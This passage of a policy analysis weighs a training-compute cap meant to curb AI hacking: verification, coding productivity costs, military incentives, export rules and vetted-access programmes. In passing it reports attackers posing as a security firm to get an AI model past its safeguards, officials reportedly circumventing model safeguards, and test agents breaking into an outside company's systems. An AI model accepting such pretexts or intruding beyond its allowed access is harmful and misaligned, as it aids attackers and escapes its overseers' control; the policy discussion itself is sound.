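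MIRI adds that such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, and that any of the technicians who visited them could report it. Chip tracking and surprise inspections would further raise the risk of discovery. This answer is persuasive for frontier-scale training, although MIRI had not yet published the full report behind its estimates.

It does not help against the small tuning run, which needs only one site. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in under four hours at full speed, or about nine and a half hours at a more realistic 40 per cent. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 20 billion total parameters would need about 320 gigabytes, a quarter of MIRI's new limit. One server with eight H100s has enough memory, and one person could operate it without technicians who might report the work. States could lower the registration limit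 to a single chip, but they would then have to inspect universities and small companies, and would still miss anyone using unregistered consumer cards.

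## What would it cost to limit AI coding ability?

A cap that limits AI's hacking ability would also limit its programming ability, so people who write and use software would bear much of the burden. A freeze would only keep them from getting better tools, while a rollback would also take away tools they use every day. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is closer to a freeze because it leaves existing models in use.

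Most studies compare programmers who use AI with programmers who don't, which helps estimate the cost of a rollback. There is much less evidence on what a freeze would cost, since that depends on models nobody has trained yet.

### More code, but not much more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the main program.

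Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. These figures count both merged and unmerged pull requests and cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase at April 2026 levels of use. Other methods gave an average effect as low as 14 per cent. Developers chose how much to use the tools, and the most productive may have used them most. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending.

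Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI tools increased coding activity much more than the number of software releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and also adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. With all these tools together, the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of published releases by 30 per cent. The study also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces it covered, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three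 months. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed work records from 718 firms and found that coding agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. Finished work did not increase significantly, and their estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 per cent.

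Review seems to delay the extra code. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports from the same research that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49 per cent, and the share reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many security flaws.

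Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as a combination of code from the previous stage and human work such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. Suppose, for illustration, that the two inputs have equal weight, human work stays the same, and the amount of code grows x-fold. Output at that stage then grows by a factor of

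(½ × x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent. If human review remains the limit, a freeze on models that write code faster would sacrifice fairly little output. The loss would be much larger if the next models could review code reliably, or write code that needs less review. Chen and Stratton expect better AI code to ease the review bottleneck eventually, but they had not seen this in their data, which end in March 2026.

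### Randomised trials

Randomised trials assign AI use by chance, so differences in skill or enthusiasm are less likely to explain the result. The largest trials tested autocomplete. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to an assistant raised completed tasks by a combined 26 per cent. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), the experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company.

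The non-profit METR got the opposite result in early 2025. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes its trial, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

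METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for programmers from the original trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. The true gain is therefore probably larger than measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

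### What a freeze would forgo

The most direct evidence on a freeze comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a trial that compared two models Anthropic had released only months apart. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal. In ordinary software development, much of the gain could disappear while the code waits for review.

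He and colleagues could not tell whether newer models had raised output at their company. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month without a major release, they found one as large as those that followed actual releases. Output did rise with experience, going up by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and roughly doubling after nine months. Some of this growth would continue under a freeze, as programmers got better at using the models they had.

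Other evidence suggests that models still have a lot of room to improve, so a freeze now would give up further gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A freeze at today's level would prevent the development of a model that did meet it, and such a model may be worth far more than the gains so far.

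### What a rollback would take away

The people who use coding agents most would give up a lot to keep them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These researchers use the agents unusually heavily and work for a company that sells them, so their answers are weak evidence of how much an ordinary programmer would give up.

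Surveys of ordinary programmers are also hard to rely on, as METR's early trial showed. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. The tools probably did not become so much less useful while the models improved. Programmers may have become more realistic, or the later survey may have reached different people.

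A rollback would also disrupt companies that have reorganised around AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. Returning to the old way of working would cost more than the 1.46-fold estimate if programmers had lost practice or no longer understood the code.

### Why revenue is a poor measure of value

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. Sales of a product such as Claude Code would not include revenue from programmers who use a general subscription or reach the same models through another company's tool, such as Cursor.

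At the company He and colleagues studied, average Claude Code spending per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request went from around $1.60 to $19. If an engineer costs the company $150,000 a year, the tools pay for themselves at the April rate only if they make the engineer's work about 7 per cent more valuable.

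Revenue can understate the value of AI coding, because many customers would pay more than they are charged and people can download open-weight models for free. OpenAI also earns no revenue from its own use of agents, although its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices. But revenue can also overstate the value. Companies may buy tools that help less than expected, and an app maker may gain customers only by taking them from another app. An AI developer's revenue also doesn't account for the time reviewers spend on bad code. Most importantly, a freeze would not eliminate today's revenue, since customers could keep paying for existing models.

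### A break-even estimate

A rough calculation can show how large a fall in cyber losses would justify a freeze. IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code* reports an estimate that American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programming labour. If the worldwide figure is $1 trillion, and AI makes this labour 5 per cent more productive net of the cost of running the models and checking their work, then coding assistance is worth V = $50 billion a year.

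Now let g be the yearly growth in this value that would come from new models and that a freeze would prevent. After t years, the yearly loss is

V × ((1 + g)^t − 1)

Demirer and colleagues give a rough basis for choosing g. They found that autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent, and that all the tools available by 2026 raised them by 30 per cent. The effect therefore tripled in about four years, which is growth of some 30 per cent a year. Part of that growth came from better scaffolds and more autonomous ways of using the models, which a freeze would still allow, so 20 per cent is a reasonable starting point for g.

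The freeze would then cost $10 billion in the first year, $22 billion in the second and $36 billion in the third, an average of about $23 billion a year. To break even on coding alone, it would have to reduce cyber losses by that much each year, which is more than the damage from two NotPetya attacks and 23 times the saving in the earlier NotPetya example.

The table shows the average yearly reduction in cyber losses needed over three years under other assumptions. The bottom row uses the largest gain in finished work that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow.

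| Productivity gain today | g = 10% | g = 20% | g = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ($10 billion a year) | $2 billion | $5 billion | $14 billion |
| 5% ($50 billion a year) | $11 billion | $23 billion | $69 billion |
| 12% ($120 billion a year) | $26 billion | $55 billion | $165 billion |

The estimated cost varies about 80-fold across the table, so any claim that the cap obviously does or doesn't pay for itself depends heavily on its assumptions. A supporter can cite the small gains in finished software and choose the top-left figure, while an opponent can cite METR's 1.8-fold speed-up within months and choose the bottom-right one. Every figure is also proportional to the assumed $1 trillion wage bill.

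A longer freeze also costs more per year. Under the starting assumptions, a one-year freeze costs $10 billion, while a five-year freeze costs an average of $39 billion a year. A temporary cap, meant to give operators time to repair their systems, therefore needs smaller yearly benefits to justify its cost than a permanent one does.

A full rollback would cost far more, because the world would lose the $50 billion it already gains each year as well as the growth. The loss would average about $73 billion a year over three years. If people could still use older models that provided half of today's value, the average would be about $48 billion.

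A supporter might reply that the cap is meant to prevent a rare disaster rather than ordinary losses. At $23 billion a year, the freeze would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by 2.3 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from a cap that leaves attackers with today's models, but if people thought such an attack was likely, the cap would be worth having even at several times the price.

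These figures cover only coding. A cap on training compute could also delay advances in medicine or science, so its full cost may be much higher. However, AI developers would save the money they now spend on ever larger training runs.

### Who would bear the cost

Some developers would lose more from a freeze than others. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers use AI most, but experienced ones get the productivity gains. In a survey by the research firm SlashData, 62 per cent of developers with at least 16 years' experience said AI had reduced their repetitive work, compared with 42 per cent of those with two years or less, according to ITmedia's *AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった* (2026). The autocomplete trials found larger gains among less experienced developers, so the pattern may have changed as the tools did.

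Some developers who blame AI for job losses might welcome a freeze, hoping it would protect jobs. ITmedia reports that by September 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20 per cent from its 2022 peak, while employment among older developers had grown. But Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of coding agents on employment at the firms they studied, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff.

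Software buyers would lose any lower prices or better products that their suppliers would have offered as AI coding improved. They might also pay more for AI itself, because the companies that own today's strongest closed models would face less competition if existing models stayed in use but nobody were allowed to train a better one.

The same rule would be hard on countries without their own AI laboratories. They could keep the open-weight models they have downloaded but could not train a rival to the American and Chinese models already above the limit. Their programmers would depend on foreign companies for the best permitted tools, on terms those companies set. These countries would still benefit from fewer attacks, perhaps more than most if their hospitals and power companies are slow to install patches. They would also have good reason to ask for guaranteed access to the strongest existing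 models before signing.

### The reply from supporters of a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team accepts that a cap set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its draft tries to limit this loss by leaving older models in use and letting the parties change the thresholds or make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. With older models still in use, it would be wrong to count the full value of today's coding tools as a loss. However, the cap could still block future tools that may be worth more, and an exception for coding would defeat a cap aimed at hacking.

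Supporters also argue that preventing cyber attacks need not justify the full cost of a cap, because a cap would also reduce other dangers, above all that of a superintelligence nobody can control. If a freeze costs $23 billion a year and people would pay $20 billion a year to reduce those other dangers, it needs to reduce cyber losses by only $3 billion a year to justify its cost.

This reply is persuasive for someone who already wants a cap for other reasons, but it doesn't justify making the cap stricter because of hacking. Suppose the danger of superintelligence justifies a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and negotiators propose lowering it to 10^25 to limit cyber capability. The lower ceiling would forbid many more training runs. Unless it also made superintelligence less likely, the reduction in cyber losses would have to cover most of the cost of forbidding those runs. If the danger of superintelligence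 already justifies a ceiling of 10^24, as Scher and colleagues believe, a 10^25 limit for cyber would add no cost.

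## Would states give up a capability their militaries want?

A cap would also take something away from armed forces and intelligence services, which have more say over treaties than programmers do. Governments have agreed to control the sale of hacking tools and not to hack for some purposes, but no major power has publicly agreed to give up the ability to hack. The actions of the United States and China in 2026 suggest that each would rather keep this ability from others than have both countries give it up.

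### What states use hacking for

Most state hacking is probably espionage. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid its own code in an update for network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the spies used it to get into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

States also hack to break things. Stuxnet, a program most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. It changed the speed of the machines while showing their operators normal readings.

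States also use offensive cyber capability to prepare for a possible war. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, where it could do damage in a crisis. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. China denied involvement.

Spies and saboteurs of this kind have to stay unnoticed for a long time, but in Irregular's exercises GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than the model before it. A cap might therefore mainly deny militaries an ability that no model has yet shown. States usually find it easier to agree not to build a weapon than to dismantle one, but each side would still have to believe that the other wasn't building it.

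### Evidence that states want the models

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. One had links to Russian military intelligence. The groups had used the models for research, translation and simple programming, and OpenAI thought they had gained little that other tools couldn't provide. If Anthropic and CrowdStrike are right about who was behind GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda, Chinese state groups went from these uses to letting models carry out most steps of an intrusion within two years.

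The American evidence consists mostly of contracts. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security. These contracts cover many kinds of work and don't show that anyone uses the agents for cyberattacks. More direct evidence came that November, when Forbes found in federal spending records that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that builds AI tools for offensive operations.

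China publishes less about its military purchases. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the cyber abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets. Both are outsiders interpreting Chinese behaviour, but a draft Chinese export rule, discussed below, supports their view. It would ban the export of high-performance AI agents used in defence and core government systems, which suggests the government expects to have such agents.

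All this is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much the models have helped, because an agency that used one to break into a foreign ministry would not announce it.

### Why possession is hard to limit

A state that signed a ban on AI hacking tools would struggle to find out whether its rivals were complying. Spies copy data and leave the original in place, so the victim may learn of the theft years later or never. Even when investigators find an intrusion, they often can't tell whether a model or a person issued the commands.

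Inspectors also cannot count the tools, since a trained model is only a file. A zero-day is even harder to declare. Unlike a missile, an exploit loses most of its value once the other side has seen it, because they would immediately repair the flaw.

Each side would therefore worry that the other was secretly training military models. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a government would gain 12 units of security if rivals and criminals went without stronger attack models, and would lose 6 by going without them itself. If a rival cheats successfully, it loses another 20. Call the chance of that q. Signing is then worth

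12 − 6 − 20q

and the government gains from the treaty as long as q is below 30 per cent. But suppose it could instead keep its own models and merely stop them from reaching criminals, which is worth 4 units and requires no trust. The treaty is now the better choice only if q is below 10 per cent. A government that can limit the spread of a capability by itself needs much stronger assurance before it will give the capability up.

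Governments would also ask for exemptions. They could argue, often correctly, that their agencies need strong models to test the defences of power stations. Militaries now buy many of their models from the companies a cap would regulate, so a cap without exemptions would limit them too. A cap that exempted military training runs would still keep new models from criminals, unless someone stole them, but it would not restrain rival states. The exemption would also give each government some data centres that inspectors could not enter.

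### What inspectors can see

A limit on training compute would avoid some of these difficulties because large training runs need buildings, chips and electricity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that states could require data centres to keep logs of how their chips were used. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove what kind of work they had done without revealing the training method. Small hidden clusters would remain a problem, but inspectors checking a compute limit would not have to know what a model was for. That is an advantage over a treaty against hacking tools, but an exemption for defensive or military training would remove it, because inspectors would then have to establish the purpose of each run.

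Daley takes his lessons from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites, and every visit was also a chance to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

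Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from science, as Daley points out. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven about 55 per cent. An expert can calculate these chances but not which one is good enough. Negotiators of a compute cap would face a similar choice about how many unexplained chips to tolerate.

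He also argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. More detailed logs would make cheating harder to hide, but might also reveal a company's training methods or a military's plans. Blurring the logs to protect those secrets would leave more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis of the logs would catch more violations but also extract more secrets. Domestic opponents of the treaty could use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

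Inspections would be an especially serious problem for a cyber agency. If inspectors learned when the agency trained a model and on how many chips, a rival could guess when the agency's next attack tools would be ready. Inspectors might also learn enough about the data centre's network to help their own governments break into it.

Daley's example is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He calls the example deliberately demanding, though he considers advance warning a weaker bargain than a cap because development could continue. He thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last, since otherwise the leader would have little reason to take part. He says that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

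A compute cap would also affect the two countries unequally. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the largest runs worldwide have probably exceeded 10^26. A cap of 10^26 would constrain American companies immediately and Chinese companies only later, perhaps after a year if their training compute grew fivefold annually. A cap of 10^25 would stop both from training larger models, but it would preserve the American lead if existing models stayed in use. Each government could therefore argue that one of these caps was designed to favor the other country.

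### Three earlier agreements

States have tried to restrain hacking before, and all three of the main attempts left governments' own abilities alone.

The first dealt with trade. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. Russia is a member, but China is not. In December 2013 the members, then 41 states, added controls related to "intrusion software", which roughly means programs that get past a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. Governments were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive regimes. The members required licences to export the systems that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

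Security researchers objected that this control covered their own work. Someone who finds a flaw like the FreeBSD overflow may send a working exploit to a maintainer in another country to prove that the flaw is serious. The explanation sent with it could count as technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 the United States proposed rules to carry out the control, but it dropped them after protests from industry and asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

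The control made some spyware companies apply for licences, but each government still decided which sales to approve. Israel, which is not a member but applies similar controls, approved exports of NSO Group's phone spyware Pegasus to foreign governments. Judging by the dispute over researchers, a rule that defines dangerous software by what it does will probably also restrict defenders, and its drafters may need years to correct it. A compute limit is easier to define but restricts defenders too.

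In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement restricted spying by its purpose, so spying for national security remained acceptable, including the theft of records on more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had blamed on China earlier that year.

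Chinese intrusions into American companies did fall. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure, such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to the Chinese security ministry, with stealing business secrets. China denied the accusations. The pledge may have helped for a while, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the threats made around the same time.

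In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms about targets and conduct. Under these norms, states should not knowingly damage another state's critical infrastructure by hacking in breach of international law, and they should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. Within six months, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with the NotPetya malware attack.

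These norms give governments a shared standard when they accuse one another, but they provide for no inspections or penalties. They also leave room for states to prepare attacks. Volt Typhoon had gained access to American infrastructure without damaging it, so China could argue that even the behaviour the Americans described did not break the rule on damage. A cap on training would be more ambitious than any of the three agreements because it would apply earlier, before anyone had a better tool.

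### Where the states' interests overlap

States might still accept some limit. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together during the Cold War. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the others that joined agreed not to acquire them. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping models with strong offensive cyber capability from weaker rivals and from criminals, whose attacks on hospitals in either country benefit neither government.

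A treaty like this would be unequal, and other countries would want something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of talks on disarmament. It was also easier to enforce than a limit on AI would be, because an AI model can be copied and downloaded.

Governments also have reason to fear their own tools. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that most experts believe came from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted British hospitals. Russia's military used the same exploit in NotPetya, which then spread to Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. This history is probably the best argument against limiting only the spread of a capability, since a tool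 that a government keeps for itself may leak.

States also share an interest in preventing accidents. If an AI agent from a Chinese military laboratory accidentally broke into an American power company, as OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials might well mistake it for the start of an attack. A cap would reduce the number of models able to cause such a scare, but sealed tests and an agreement to telephone each other would not require either government to give up a capability.

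### China's draft export ban

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the banned exports would include AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need a licence. The drafters thus treat discovery as less dangerous than attack, much as the Wassenaar members did when they exempted disclosure.

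The ministry's explanation supports the argument from shared interests. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) report that a spokesperson warned such technology could endanger both national security and humanity's common security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. The spokesperson also called for international cooperation on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, saw an economic motive as well, telling The Straits Times that Beijing was targeting industries in which China holds a growing edge (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

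But these are export rules, so a Chinese company could train the best attack model in the world and hand it to the Chinese army. The draft would limit who else gets the technology without prohibiting anyone from owning it.

The draft has a large gap even as a limit on spread, because it would exempt technology already in the public domain, for instance through an open-source release or an academic paper. ARTEX would presumably be exempt, because its developer had already published it. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to release powerful models before the rules become final. It is less clear how the rules would treat the first publication of a dangerous tool. Exporters have had to register the listed technologies since 16 October, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.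 Some Chinese developers have reduced their models' hacking skill, but they are still free to keep a stronger version at home.

One part of the draft is more encouraging for supporters of a cap. It would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the compute figure by 20 October, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. If adopted, the draft would give China the same legal compute threshold, measured in the same unit, as President Biden's revoked order. An agreed way of counting compute would save negotiators some work, though states that accepted it would still be far from accepting a cap.

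### The American suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. By 13 June, the US Commerce Department had ordered a block on foreign access to both, according to Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, in the South China Morning Post. The order covered all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

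Accounts of the reason differ slightly. Chow wrote that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, while Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department. In both accounts, the fear was that foreigners would use the models for attacks.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, reportedly around 100, that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* adds that investors had warned the freeze was giving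 Chinese competitors time to catch up.

The episode shows that a government can act within days of a release, faster than a treaty could, and will impose real costs on one of its own companies over cyber risk. But the order targeted foreigners' access. It didn't require Anthropic to delete the models or stop training their successors, and American defenders were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The government also abandoned the restriction after less than three weeks, possibly in part because it feared losing ground to China. A cap would expose the government to the same pressure for years.

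The Chinese draft and the American order are fairly good evidence that both governments now consider strong cyber models dangerous in the wrong hands. They would have to believe this before they agreed to anything more, but neither document is evidence that a government would limit what it has itself.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to discuss AI, though not a limit on training. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two sides to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. An AI-run intrusion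 into a power company seems an obvious candidate, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would be unlikely to report it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He also said "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Exchanging testing methods could eventually help negotiators agree on what counts as a dangerous cyber ability. But each side might hold back its best hacking tests, because they would show the other what it knows how to do.

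Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi spoke more generally of guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

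Even if both governments kept this promise, it would hardly restrict hacking. Humans approved the main steps of the GTG-1002 campaign, and espionage may not count as a major military action. The promise would matter more for an attack that cut off a country's electricity, because a commander would presumably have to approve it.

The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's government objected and threatened countermeasures. Washington is in effect already limiting China's training compute and no one else's, so Beijing has reason to suspect that an American proposal for a joint cap would also be meant to limit only China.

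Trump has opposed slowing AI development. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to be careful". Bessent had said in June that the biggest risk for America was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government with these views has little reason to accept a limit on training compute unless it comes to fear its own models more than its rival's.

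China's public position is less hostile to international rules, but it doesn't include a proposal to slow AI development. Xi and the commerce ministry call for safety, human control and cooperation. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry also presents AI as a source of shared prosperity. An official at China's economic planning agency told reporters that China would build in security measures as it develops AI. None of these statements includes an offer to stop training larger models if the United States does the same.

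American policy could change. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, just after Trump's party suffered losses in the midterm elections. But her argument was about losing control of AI, which threatens every government, including the one that builds it. Loss of control is a more promising basis for a treaty than hacking, because a government can expect to benefit from its own hackers but not from a system that nobody controls.

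## Could vetted access do the work of a cap?

Under vetted access, developers can train as strong a model as they like but let only approved users use it for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI already started doing this without a treaty. It gives defenders some months with better tools than most attackers have. It can't stop another developer from publishing a similar model, and it doesn't affect what happens inside the laboratories before a release.

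### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

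In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous work. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants help with exploits also needs evidence that it does security testing, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. A small firm without either can instead offer, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent client reference.

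Checks like these would probably have exposed the operators of GTG-1002, who told Claude that they worked for a security firm. The checks would be less of an obstacle to an intelligence service willing to register a company, hire two certified testers and wait a year. Applicants also attest to their own security controls, such as background checks, so part of the vetting depends on their honesty.

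Anthropic keeps approved users' data to look for misuse, and people review the automated alerts by default. It keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though some customers are exempt. No tier permits extortion, attacks that knock a service offline, or physical damage. Cycode, a software security company in the programme, says Anthropic will not unlock ransomware development or mass data theft for anyone.

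The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to look for flaws in their own source code and fix them. Safeguards may interrupt users who analyse malware or try to confirm that an exploit works.

### OpenAI's programmes

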